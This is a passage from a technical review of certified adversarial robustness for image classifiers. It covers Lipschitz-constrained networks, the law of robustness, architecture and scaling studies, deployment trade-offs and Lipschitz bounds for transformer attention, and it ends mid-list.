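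Hu and colleagues attribute part of the lost accuracy to a loose bound on how much a residual block can stretch its input. If f has a Lipschitz constant of K, the usual bound for x + f(x) is 1 + K. This is exact only if f's output points the same way as its input in the direction f stretches most. Directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. If they are perpendicular and K = 1, a block stretches a vector by at most √2 instead of 2. Over ten blocks, the product of the usual bounds is 1,024, but the actual stretch is at most 32. Training against the loose bound therefore restricts the network far more than necessary.

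Each block in LiResNet computes x + Conv(x) and applies the activation only afterwards. The sum is a convolution whose kernel is the original one with 1 added to the central weight that connects each channel to itself, so power iteration can estimate the norm of the whole block at once. LiResNet's certified accuracy increased with depth. This may be due to greater capacity, but the design also tightened the bound and let gradients flow more easily through the direct path.

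Hu and colleagues also changed the loss. An earlier method raises the score of the strongest rival class by the most it could gain on the correct class within the perturbation budget, and penalises the network if the raised score is then the higher of the two. Only one rival therefore affects the loss for an image at each step. During the first 100 passes through Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the strongest rival changed from one pass to the next for over 30% of the images, compared with about 10% for CIFAR-10. Training may thus push one boundary away from an image while another moves closer.

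The replacement loss, Efficient Margin Maximization (EMMA), raises the scores of all rival classes at once, each by εᵢ · Kᵢ. Kᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the correct score and rival i's score, and εᵢ is the radius the network can currently certify against that rival, limited to the range from 0 to the target ε. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.2, Kᵢ is 1 and the target is 0.5. The current radius is 0.2, so EMMA raises the rival by 0.2 and produces an exact tie, whereas using the full target would put the rival 0.3 ahead. If the rival is already ahead, the radius is 0 and EMMA adds nothing. The loss therefore adds no margin requirement until the network classifies the example correctly, and the required margin then grows only as the certified radius grows. This means that better results with EMMA are evidence about the loss as well as about underfitting.

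In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu and colleagues found another effective way to add capacity. They put large dense layers, in which every output depends on every input, at the end of a residual network and used a matrix factorisation to keep these layers orthogonal.

Prach and Lampert tested the underfitting explanation. They removed the random crops, flips and patches usually applied to the training images, set the offset to √2, which corresponds to a radius of 1, and trained for 3,000 passes. Both a convolutional network and a fully connected one learned the CIFAR-10 training set robustly. The fully connected network had almost perfect CRA on the training images even at a radius of 1, seven times the usual radius. Both networks did much worse on test images at every radius. Normal training with varied images also leaves a gap, with a convolutional network reaching a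 CRA of 93% on the training set and 62% on the test set.

The networks can therefore fit CIFAR-10, and their main problem is generalising to new images. But robust fitting took many passes over the data, so networks trained for less time may well have underfitted. Prach and Lampert also caution that their networks, which had enough capacity for 50,000 images, may not have enough for a much larger training set. Their test does not cover ImageNet, where CRA was still rising as LipNeXt networks were widened to a billion parameters, so underfitting remains plausible there.

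### Too few training images

To measure the effect of the amount of data, Prach and Lampert trained networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10. They made proportionally more passes over smaller subsets to keep the total computation constant. Each doubling of the data raised CRA by about 5 percentage points. Longer training on the same images helped much less, and the gains levelled off. After long training, convolutional and fully connected networks performed about equally well, which is surprising because convolutions greatly help ordinary image classifiers.

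Results on MNIST and CIFAR-100 suggest that CRA follows an S-shaped curve as the number of training images grows. It stays near chance with very few images, then rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their number, and flattens as it approaches 100%. Prach and Lampert offer a tentative explanation based on the distance from a test image to the nearest training image. On CIFAR-10, that distance also shrinks roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images, but very slowly, as if the images varied in about 28 independent directions. At that rate, it would take about 10³¹ images to bring the typical nearest neighbour within a distance of about 1, so a robust classifier could not in practice work simply by comparing each new image with stored ones.

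Images generated by diffusion models can extend the training set beyond the 50,000 real ones, and they also raised LipNeXt's results. Altstidl and colleagues used them in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*. Prach and Lampert used a million generated images and found that CRA kept rising, but the gains diminished if the network stayed the same size. The strongest result they cite, from Hu and colleagues' *Recipe*, is a CRA of 78.1% with about a million extra images. At five points per doubling, starting from 62% with 50,000 images, CRA would have reached about 84%. The shortfall could be due to the quality of the generated images, the size of the network or smaller gains per doubling as the dataset grows. Hu and colleagues also filtered their generated images with a model trained on 940 million others, so some of the gain may come from information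 that CIFAR-10 does not contain.

Prach and Lampert construct a case in which robust classification needs far more data than ordinary classification. Each input has d − 1 large coordinates, all equal to 1 or −1, and one tiny coordinate equal to δ or −δ. The sign of the tiny coordinate is always the correct label. The large coordinates also determine the label, but through an arbitrary table with a separate random entry for every combination of signs.

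A classifier that reads the tiny coordinate is always right on unperturbed inputs, but a perturbation of size δ can erase the information in that coordinate. A robust classifier has to use the large coordinates instead. It would be perfect if it knew the whole table, but it can learn the entries only by seeing them. For a training set of 50,000 examples, the construction uses 22 large coordinates, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of these, and the classifier can only guess the rest, so its robust accuracy is at most 50.6% on average. Each additional coordinate doubles the number of combinations, so the data needed grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

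The theorem shows only that such a gap is possible, and real images are not random tables. To look for a similar gap in CIFAR-10, Prach and Lampert used its principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They kept only some of the 3,072 components and trained both ordinary and 1-Lipschitz networks on the result. Figures are percentages.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, training CRA | 1-Lipschitz network, test CRA |
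|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 64 | 31 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 89 | 61 |
| 513–3,072 | 2 | 85 | 9 | 9 |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74 | 86 | 65 | 35 |
| All | 100 | 94 | 93 | 62 |

An ordinary network can reach 85% accuracy from fine detail that accounts for 2% of the variance, whereas the 1-Lipschitz network does no better than chance on it. By contrast, the 16 strongest components are large enough to use robustly but do not generalise well. Prach and Lampert think this resembles their constructed case.

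The resemblance is only partial. An ordinary network reaches 91% accuracy on components 1 to 512, but the 1-Lipschitz network has a CRA of 61% on them, almost the same as on complete images, so losing the finest detail explains little of the gap. Components 17 to 512 make the greatest difference, and adding them to the first 16 nearly doubles CRA. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of roughly a quarter of the full range, so the fine detail, with 2% of the variance, has a typical length of about 2, well above the budget of 0.14. The part that separates the classes may be much smaller, but the total size of the fine detail would not by itself prevent a robust classifier from using it. The argument from size is stronger for the last 1,024 components, which have 0.02% of the variance and a typical length of about 0.2, and on which an ordinary network still reaches 39%.

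### A conflict in the task itself

More data cannot help if no classifier is both robust and accurate. Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that the two goals can conflict in this way, and Prach and Lampert cite several later papers that found such conflicts for particular kinds of data. A simple case is a task with one large feature that matches the label for 90% of images and one tiny feature that matches it for all of them. If the large feature carries no other information about the label, a classifier that ignores the tiny one cannot exceed 90% accuracy, however many images it learns from. In the constructed case with the random table, by contrast, a perfect robust classifier exists but is hard to find.

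Whether robustness conflicts with accuracy in image classification depends on how far apart the classes lie. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) concluded that "robustness is not inherently at odds with accuracy". Béthune and colleagues report that Yang's team found the classes to be separated in most of the datasets they studied, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. The distances that Huster and colleagues measured also support this conclusion, since they far exceed the usual perturbation budget. Prach and Lampert add that people label these images accurately and are unaffected by such small changes.

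Like the cone construction, these distances show only that a robust and accurate function exists for the images measured. A network may still fail to learn it, and new images may lie closer to other classes. The human example is stronger evidence that a function can be robust and accurate on new images, but people have seen far more than 50,000 pictures.

A conflict does arise at larger budgets. Once the radius exceeds half the distance between two differently labelled images, a classifier can extend it at one of them only by reducing the radius or losing the correct label at the other. In the example of points on a line, neighbours are 1 apart, so no classifier can label them all correctly with radii above 0.5. The zigzag reaches that limit at every point. The straight line certifies the points at 0 with a radius of 2.5 but mislabels the points at 1.

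Béthune and colleagues describe the best function for a given decision boundary as the signed distance to that boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This function is 1-Lipschitz, and its certificate exactly equals the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Up to that limit, robustness does not reduce accuracy. For a larger average radius, the boundary has to move, so some inputs are misclassified. At the usual perturbation budget, CIFAR-10 seems to be far below the point where the boundary would have to move. The trade-off in the experiments by Chiron and colleagues is therefore better evidence about trained networks than about a limit of the task.

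### How the explanations interact

Béthune and colleagues varied the loss and the amount of data together, which shows how strongly the two interact. They trained 1-Lipschitz convolutional networks on fractions of CIFAR-10, without varying the images, and tested them with both projected gradient descent and certificates. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and the last three columns use a budget of 36/255.

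| Multiplier | Clean, 5% of data | Clean, all data | CRA, 5% of data | CRA, all data | Under attack, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 44.5 | 62.8 | 26.6 | 30.8 | 52.5 |
| 4 | 45.1 | 62.1 | 30.5 | 42.9 | 56.8 |
| 2 | 45.6 | 56.8 | 34.4 | 44.6 | 53.5 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 51.0 | 35.8 | 43.3 | 48.2 |
| 0.5 | 41.8 | 45.0 | 36.3 | 39.8 | 43.4 |

The value of more data depends on the loss. Twenty times as much data adds 12.4 points of CRA at a multiplier of 4 but only 3.5 at a multiplier of 0.5, where the loss favours wide margins so strongly that the network makes little use of the extra images. The gains here are all smaller than the five points per doubling that Prach and Lampert found in their particular set-up.

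CRA can even fall as data increase if the scale changes too. Calibrated networks in the study by Chiron and colleagues had a CRA of 37.6% with 10,000 images and 25.8% with 50,000. With more images, their method produced a larger constant, 34.7 instead of 15.7, which raised clean accuracy from 77.4% to 86.9% but weakened the certificates.

CRA also exaggerates the trade-off, because certificates become looser as the multiplier grows. Accuracy under attack is only 3.6 points above CRA at a multiplier of 0.5, but 21.7 points above it at 8. Between multipliers of 2 and 4, CRA falls slightly while clean accuracy and accuracy under attack both rise. Some of the apparent loss of robustness may therefore come from looser certificates, although a stronger attack could narrow the gap.

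The study by Chiron and colleagues also includes an adversarially trained network, which has no certificate. Its clean accuracy of 87.0% is slightly above that of the network with a constant of 16, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 61.9%, compared with 46.1%. Both networks learned from the same 50,000 images, so neither a shortage of data nor a conflict in the task can by itself explain the 16-point difference. The comparison is imperfect because adversarial training aims directly at accuracy under attack and the two architectures are not identical. It still suggests that constrained networks fall short of what the same data allow, perhaps because limiting the slope everywhere is stricter than robustness near the images requires.

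## Does a robust classifier need to be larger?

A Lipschitz limit restricts the functions that a network can express. This matters little if simple functions can classify images robustly, but robust classification may need more capacity than ordinary classification. Researchers have argued that it does ever since the early experiments with adversarial training.

### Small networks under adversarial training

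Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a series of convolutional networks on MNIST. The smallest had 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and 64 hidden units, and each later network doubled these numbers. Small networks could learn to classify ordinary digits, but when they were trained on digits perturbed by projected gradient descent, with a maximum norm of 0.3, they gave every image the same label. Wider networks learned from the perturbed digits, and their loss under attack fell as their width increased.

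Madry and colleagues explain this geometrically. A straight line may separate two groups of points in a plane but cut through the squares around them, which contain all their perturbed versions. A robust boundary has to bend around these squares, which makes it more complicated. A network that cannot form such a boundary will mislabel many perturbed images, and the log-loss penalizes confident errors so heavily that giving every image the same output can produce a lower loss.

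Making a network larger seems to help much less without adversarial training. Larger ordinary networks withstood one-step attacks better in the same experiments, but *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found no real gain under Carlini and Wagner's attack. That paper suggests that larger networks have smaller gradients, which weakens attacks that follow the gradient. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) had found that ordinary networks were most robust at an intermediate size, while adversarially trained ones improved up to the largest size tested, with some exceptions under iterated attacks.

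A small network may not be robust because it cannot represent a robust classifier or because training does not find one. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) isolates the first cause by constructing tasks in which a simple accurate classifier exists but every robust one is more complex.

In one task, the label is 1 or −1, and each of n input numbers equals the label with probability 51% and its opposite otherwise. The sign of their sum is an accurate classifier. For n = 100,000, the sum lies on average 2,000 on the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of about 316. An attacker who can change each number by 0.5 can shift the sum by 50,000. A linear classifier that reads only one number withstands this attack, but it is right only 51% of the time. Rounding every number to 1 or −1 before adding undoes the attack, but makes the classifier nonlinear.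 Linear classifiers must therefore trade accuracy for robustness on this task, even though a nonlinear classifier can achieve both.

Rounding adds little complexity, so Nakkiran also gives a harder case. One small number in the input reveals the label, but an attacker can erase it. A robust classifier therefore has to work out the label from the remaining bits, using a function that is very hard to compute. If that function is a random table, the robust classifier has to store every entry, whereas an ordinary one needs only a single weight. Prach and Lampert later used a similar example to show that robust learning can need more data, but Nakkiran's argument applies even with unlimited data. Nakkiran acknowledges that functions this hard are unlikely to occur in nature, so the example proves only that such a gap in capacity is possible.

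### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower bound that covers many kinds of model, including deep networks. There are n training examples with d numbers each, the labels lie between −1 and 1, and the model has p parameters. The theorem makes four assumptions:

1. The labels are noisy. Even for a known input, the label varies, with an average variance of σ².
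2. The model fits the training labels below the noise level, so its mean squared error is at most σ² − a for some positive a. The best possible prediction has an error of about σ², so the model must have memorised some of the noise.
3. The inputs are isoperimetric, which means that the output of any smooth function stays close to its average on almost all inputs.
4. The parameters are bounded in size, by a polynomial in n and d, and a small change in them changes the output only slightly.

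With high probability, every such model then satisfies

Lipschitz constant ≥ (a/σ) · √(nd/p)

up to constant and logarithmic factors. About n parameters are normally enough to fit n labels. To do so with a Lipschitz constant near 1, a model needs about nd.

The third assumption has an exact form. If f has a Lipschitz constant of L, the probability that f(x) differs from its average by t or more is at most

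2 · exp(−dt² / (2cL²))

where c depends on the distribution. Points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 satisfy this with a moderate c. As d grows, a function with a fixed L becomes almost constant on nearly the whole sphere.

The proof idea is easiest to follow with labels that are coin flips, 1 or −1. Take one fixed function with a Lipschitz constant of L. Its average is at least 1 away from one of the two labels, so the probability that it outputs that label on a random input is at most about exp(−d/L²), leaving out constants. Roughly half of the n examples have that label, so the probability of fitting them all is at most about exp(−nd/L²). For a set of N functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most N times as large:

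N · exp(−nd/L²) = exp(log N − nd/L²)

This is tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L². A model with p parameters can express infinitely many functions, but a fine grid of parameter values approximates all of them, and the log of the number of grid points is roughly proportional to p. So p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

The bound is nearly the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart, so a function with one bump per training point can fit any labels with a moderate slope, much like the cone construction by Huster and colleagues. This function needs n(d + 1) parameters to store the d coordinates and the label of each of the n points. A function with fewer parameters, p, can store a projection of each point onto p/n dimensions. The projection shrinks the distances between points by a factor of about √(nd/p), so the bumps must be steeper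 by the same factor.

### What the law implies for real images

Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with the MNIST experiments by Madry and colleagues, in a discussion they call highly speculative. In those experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. MNIST has 60,000 training images (n), so if they vary in 15 to 150 effective dimensions (d), nd is roughly 1 to 10 million. This range overlaps with the parameter counts at which accuracy rose, but the overlap is weak evidence for the law because the possible values of d span a factor of ten.

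They also suggest that robust ImageNet classifiers may need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robustly trained networks of the time. This estimate assumes 14 million images and an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the 200,000 numbers in each image. Another estimate in the same paper is that ImageNet's dimension is about 40, which would reduce the requirement to 560 million parameters.

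For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072. A common wide residual network with 28 layers has 36.5 million parameters. Without constants, the law gives

√(50,000 × 3,072 / 36,500,000) ≈ 2

The figure of 2 is only illustrative. An explicit bound in the paper's proof has a factor of a/100, where a is less than 1, which would reduce the figure to less than 0.02. Setting the dimension to roughly 28, the number of independent directions that Prach and Lampert's distance measurements suggest, would instead reduce it from 2 to 0.2. The formal theorem allows the data to be a mixture of isoperimetric groups, such as one for each class, but only if there are enough examples. For ten groups and a 1% chance of failure, it requires at least about 900,000 images.

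Even at face value, a constant of 2 requires far more robustness than researchers normally test. The theorem assumes inputs with a length of about 1, whereas a CIFAR-10 image, measured from the average image, has a length of about 14. If a function outputs 1 or −1 at an image and its sign decides the label, its certified radius in ordinary pixel units is about 14/L. For each radius, the table gives the largest L that allows it and the number of parameters the law would then require, nd/L², again without constants.

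| Certified radius (2-norm) | Largest L | Parameters required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14, the usual budget | 98 | 16,000 |
| 2.29, half the class separation for 95% of images | 6.1 | 4.2 million |
| 6.8 | 2.0 | 36.5 million |
| 13.9 | 1 | 154 million |

The law therefore gives no reason to think that current CIFAR-10 networks are too small for the usual budget. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) notes that isoperimetry improves on a standard bound only when L is below √(d/c), which is 55 for CIFAR-10 if c = 1, and the L of 98 in the first row is above that limit. Béthune and colleagues' experiment with random labels is consistent with this, since their 1-Lipschitz network certified most of those labels at the usual budget.

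The theorem also does not apply to a classifier that does not fit the noise in the labels. For example, if the label depends only on whether an image is brighter than average, a linear function with d weights can be accurate and smooth however many images there are. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level could avoid their conclusion. People label most CIFAR-10 images consistently, so it is unclear how much noise there is to fit. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively treat the errors of a good ordinary classifier as the noise, but this is an interpretation and not part of the proof.

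Finally, the law concerns the Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space. A function can fit the data with a tiny average slope and still have a large Lipschitz constant. Adversarially trained networks, which are flat near the images but not elsewhere, could therefore be robust in practice with fewer parameters than the law requires for a small Lipschitz constant.

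Later work has relaxed several assumptions. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves versions for a weaker form of isoperimetry and for models with several outputs. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites an extension from squared error to common classification losses. The limit on parameter size is harder to remove, because Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate the law. For two-layer networks with ReLU and similar activations, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves the law without that limit, up to a logarithmic factor.

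Dropping isoperimetry weakens the conclusion much more. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) gives a bound of order n^(1/d) for any data in a bounded region. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, and a thousand times as many images would hardly change it.

### Where extra capacity helps

The law depends on the number of parameters and only weakly on their arrangement. For a network with K layers, Bubeck and Sellke obtain the bound √(nd/(Kp)), which would favour depth over width. The factor K almost disappears if the product of the layers' norms is polynomially bounded, and they cite Parseval networks as one method that helps with this. In experiments with adversarial training, however, the arrangement matters a great deal.

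Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, varied the depth of a 34-layer wide residual network. It has three stages of five residual blocks each, and the number of channels doubles from one stage to the next. The researchers trained all 125 combinations of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks per stage on CIFAR-10, then attacked them with 20 steps of projected gradient descent that could change each pixel by at most 8 grey levels.

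Some networks with about 20 million parameters were more robust than networks with over 80 million. Among those with about 20 million, accuracy under attack differed by up to 6 percentage points. The five most robust networks all had one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and 22 million parameters, about half as many as the standard network, which ranked 45th for robustness.

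Picking the best of 125 networks by their test results favours lucky ones, but Huang and colleagues also changed one stage at a time. Removing blocks from either of the first two stages lowered robustness, while removing them from the last stage raised it. Width had a similar effect. Reducing the last stage to 40% of its width gave about 54% accuracy under attack, similar to the best network in the search, with 17 million parameters, but reducing it to 20% was harmful. A block in the last stage has about 16 times as many weights as one in the first, so small changes there greatly affect the network's total size.

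Huang and colleagues attribute the harm from extra capacity to a larger Lipschitz constant. They prove that a network with random weights has an expected constant of at most the product, over its layers, of

(√h₁ + √h₂) · s

where h₁ and h₂ are a layer's input and output widths and s is the standard deviation of its weights. The bound grows with width if s stays fixed. In practice, designers usually choose starting weights with s proportional to 1/√h, which cancels the growth. The theorem also describes random rather than trained weights, and gives only an upper bound. It doesn't explain why extra capacity helps in the early stages and hurts in the last one.

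*RobArch* (2023) found a similar pattern in networks with four stages. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer residual network, has 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks in its stages, while the most robust arrangement in the study had 5, 8, 13 and 1. Networks with five or six stages were much less robust than those with three or four.

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, express the preferred shape as a ratio. They divide the number of channels in each stage by its number of blocks, then average the results for all stages except the last. For ResNet-50, this gives (64/3 + 128/4 + 256/6)/3 = 32. They sampled random networks, each with close to ResNet-50's 26 million parameters, and trained them adversarially on ImageNet. The most robust had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5, so they were deeper and narrower than ResNet-50. Training became unstable when the ratio was close to zero.

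The *RobArch* network has a ratio of about 16, close to this range. The best network in Huang and colleagues' search classifies much smaller images and has a ratio of about 32. The evidence for a small last stage is therefore more consistent than the evidence for any one best ratio.

Peng and colleagues also tested changes that hardly affect a network's size. The table gives ImageNet accuracies in per cent. The attack took ten steps and could change each pixel by up to 4 grey levels.

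| Change to ResNet-50 | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1 | 30.6 |
| Shrink the image later in the network | 57.1 | 33.1 |
| 96 channels in the first layer instead of 64 | 57.3 | 32.1 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which rescale each channel using the whole image | 57.8 | 32.6 |
| SiLU, a smooth activation, instead of ReLU | 58.2 | 34.1 |

Each change raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Combining all the design rules raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 39.8% to 46.3% for a 101-layer network on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the gain for a network with 267 million parameters was smaller, from 65.0% to 66.3%. A larger network may therefore do better partly because of its shape, and comparing sizes is informative only if the designs are otherwise alike.

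### Scaling laws and a predicted plateau

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the effect of size within one family of designs. They adversarially trained wide residual networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. To the results they fitted the formula

loss = A/p^α + B/n^β + E

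where p is the number of parameters, n is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E remains however large both become. Better generated images lower both B and E, so Bartoldson and colleagues made these two depend on image quality.

Training takes about 7,800 · p · n arithmetic operations, so a fixed amount of computation limits the product of p and n. With high-quality images, it is best to increase both at about the same rate as more computation becomes available. For ten times the computation, the fitted formula recommends about 3.0 times as many parameters and 3.3 times as many images. By this formula, the previous record network was too large for its training data. It had 267 million parameters and was 70.7% accurate under AutoAttack when the attack could change each pixel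 by up to 8 grey levels. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6% with the same amount of training computation.

A network trained on 500 million images set a record in 2024, with 73.7% accuracy under attack and 93.7% clean accuracy. In 2017, the wide network trained by Madry and colleagues reached 45.8% against a weaker attack with the same perturbation limit. Larger networks account for only part of the improvement, because training data and methods also changed.

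The fitted formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, hundreds of millions of times more than the best network used. The forecast extends the fitted curve far beyond the data and covers only one family of networks, so a better architecture or training method could change it.

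To find out what might cause the plateau, three members of Bartoldson's team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. Assuming people would label all the other images correctly, average human accuracy on the full test set would be 90.5%. The team judged 727 of these misclassified images invalid, because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or produced a convincing picture of another class. Without those images, the network's accuracy would be 79.5% and the human average 96.5%.

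If this is right, part of the remaining error comes from the test, and increasing capacity could not remove it. The close match between the human figure and the predicted plateau may be a coincidence. Only three people took part, they also mislabelled some of the unaltered images, and the attack was designed to fool a particular network.

More recent studies also link size to robustness, but not always to robustness against an attacker. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the average success rate of its attacks falls by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. That average covers random noise, masks and image corruptions, none of which involves a search for the worst perturbation. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that, when language models that classify text are trained adversarially, larger models need fewer adversarial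 examples but more computation per round. After training against a weaker attack, models of every size missed the target of reducing a strong attack's success rate to 10%.

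## Why are defences built into the model harder to deploy?

Anyone who wants a 1-Lipschitz classifier has to design and train it as one. An organisation that already uses an image classifier may have spent heavily on training it, or may only rent access to it over the internet. Such an organisation can more easily adopt a defence that leaves the model unchanged, even if it protects less well.

### Model-specific and model-agnostic defences

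In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) distinguish "model-specific" from "model-agnostic" defences. They cite Parseval networks as an example of model-specific defences, which "enforce model properties such as invariance and smoothness" during training. Model-agnostic defences "try to remove adversarial perturbations from the input" before it reaches the classifier. Moustapha Cissé, the first author of the Parseval paper, is also an author of this one.

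Guo and colleagues objected to model-specific defences because of security rather than inconvenience. Such defences assume that the attacker uses a particular norm or number of steps, and an attacker who learns this can choose a different one. This violates Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

What a defence requires someone to change matters more for deployment. In this broader sense, a defence is model-agnostic if it can be put around any trained classifier without altering it. This includes randomised smoothing as well as input cleaning. A defence is model-specific if it changes the architecture, the weights or the training.

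Adversarial training is easier to deploy than a 1-Lipschitz network, although Guo and colleagues count it as model-specific and it does require retraining. It works with almost any architecture that can pass gradients back to its input, so an engineer can keep the existing layers and most of the training code. A 1-Lipschitz network needs different layers as well as new weights.

Some defences are hard to classify as either built into the model or separate from it. Guo and colleagues got the best results from input transformations when they also trained the classifier on transformed images. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list ADNet, a network that detects adversarial examples, under "model modification" with Parseval networks, yet they describe it as a module independent of any particular classifier.

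### New weights for every model

Rescaling an ordinary network's scores makes it 1-Lipschitz but leaves its certified radii tiny. A better estimate of the Lipschitz constant would not help much, because many images lie close to a decision boundary. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for an ordinary 56-layer residual network. The margin was 10.2 at the image and fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A valid certificate cannot exceed the distance to the boundary, so no calculation could certify this network for that image at the usual budget of 0.14. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

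The weights therefore have to change, and the designer cannot simply reuse what an existing network has learned. This is a serious loss when that network was trained on far more images than the designer has. Hu and colleagues leave training LipNeXt on large collections of captioned images to future work. A constrained network trained once on such a collection could give many users a common starting point. Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan found some support for this idea in a transfer experiment, where networks trained with a penalty on ImageNet kept part of their robustness when adapted to CIFAR-10 without the penalty, though without a certificate.

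Constrained layers also tend to train more slowly, and networks built from them often need to be large. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt takes the equivalent of 17.8 minutes per pass through ImageNet on a machine with eight H100 processors, or about 30 hours per hundred passes. A large company can easily afford this, but a hospital or small manufacturer may not.

The work must be repeated whenever the model changes. If the owner adds classes or collects new images, the next version must again satisfy the constraint, and the owner must retune the loss that balances clean accuracy against certified radius. For an owner who retrains regularly anyway, the only extra work is the difference between constrained and ordinary training. An external defence may also need adjusting. For example, a cleaning network tuned to one classifier may work less well with its successor.

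A customer who can access a model only through an online interface cannot use a built-in defence unless the provider installs it. The customer can send images and receive labels, but cannot replace a layer, constrain a weight or compute a Lipschitz constant.

### Standard components that break the bound

Many ordinary networks also contain components that have no useful Lipschitz bound. Batch normalisation is one of the less severe cases. It scales each channel, which can amplify a change in its input. After training, an engineer can merge it into the preceding convolution without changing the network's output, but the amplification remains because the merged convolution has a larger norm than the original.

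Transformers, the architecture behind most language models and many recent image models, raise harder problems. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are fragments of text or patches of an image, and represents each as a list of numbers. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of each token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Unlike batch normalisation, it recomputes these statistics for every input. Brau and colleagues point out that it can amplify small changes without limit as a token's numbers become more alike. Software usually adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, but with the common choice of 10⁻⁵, one layer can still amplify a small change about 316 times.

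The other problem is dot-product attention, which lets a transformer combine information from different tokens. It replaces each token with a weighted average of transformed versions of all tokens. To find the weights for token i, it turns token i into a list of numbers called a query and every token j into a list called a key. The dot product of the query and each key, divided by √d, gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1.

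Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) that this operation has no global Lipschitz constant. A small example shows why. Let every token be a single number that serves as its own query, key and value, and take the three tokens 0, t and −t. The first token's query is 0, so all its scores are 0, all its weights are 1/3, and its output is 0. If the first token changes from 0 to a small number h, the weights shift slightly towards t and away from −t, and the output becomes approximately

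h · (1 + 2t²) / 3

Attention weights depend on the input they multiply, unlike the fixed weights of an ordinary layer, so there may be no limit on how much attention amplifies a small change to its input. Take one-dimensional dot-product attention over three tokens at −t, 0 and t, with the query, key and value weights all set to 1. The token at zero gives every token equal weight, however large t is. Moving it slightly shifts those weights, and if the other tokens are far enough apart, even a slight shift can change the weighted average by any amount. The output at that token changes by about 1 times the size of the move when t = 1, 67 times when t = 10 and 6,667 times when t = 100.

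Luo and colleagues note that attention does have a bound when its inputs are limited in size, and that this bound grows with both the size of the inputs and the number of tokens. Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image model can have a finite bound, but it may still be far too large to give a useful certificate.

One remedy is to score each pair of tokens by the negative squared distance between query and key. In the example with t = 10, the two distant tokens then have a weight of about e⁻¹⁰⁰ each, and the amplification falls from 67 to almost exactly 1. Kim and colleagues prove that this form is Lipschitz if queries and keys use the same weights, but is not guaranteed to be if the weights differ. *LipsFormer* (2023), which redesigns the image transformer, cites their finding that sharing these weights lowers performance. Brau and colleagues note that the Lipschitz bound also gets worse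 as the sequence gets longer.

*LipsFormer* instead uses the cosine of the angle between query and key, which cannot exceed 1 however long the two lists are. A small constant in the denominator keeps the calculation stable when a list is close to zero. The design also replaces layer normalisation with a step that only subtracts the average, and multiplies the output of each residual block by a small factor α. If there are M blocks, α is 1/M, and no block has a Lipschitz constant above κ, the whole network's constant is at most

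(1 + κ/M)ᴹ ≤ e^κ

This limit does not depend on depth, but it is useful only if κ is small. The limit is 148 for κ = 5 and about 5 × 10²¹ for κ = 50.

### Transformers with an enforced bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, point out that LipsFormer does not constrain its weight matrices during training, so κ can grow. They set out to train transformers with a bound that holds throughout, and made these changes to the standard design:

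1. Each residual connection returns a weighted average, with weight 1/N on the block's output and (N − 1)/N on its input, where N is the number of layers.
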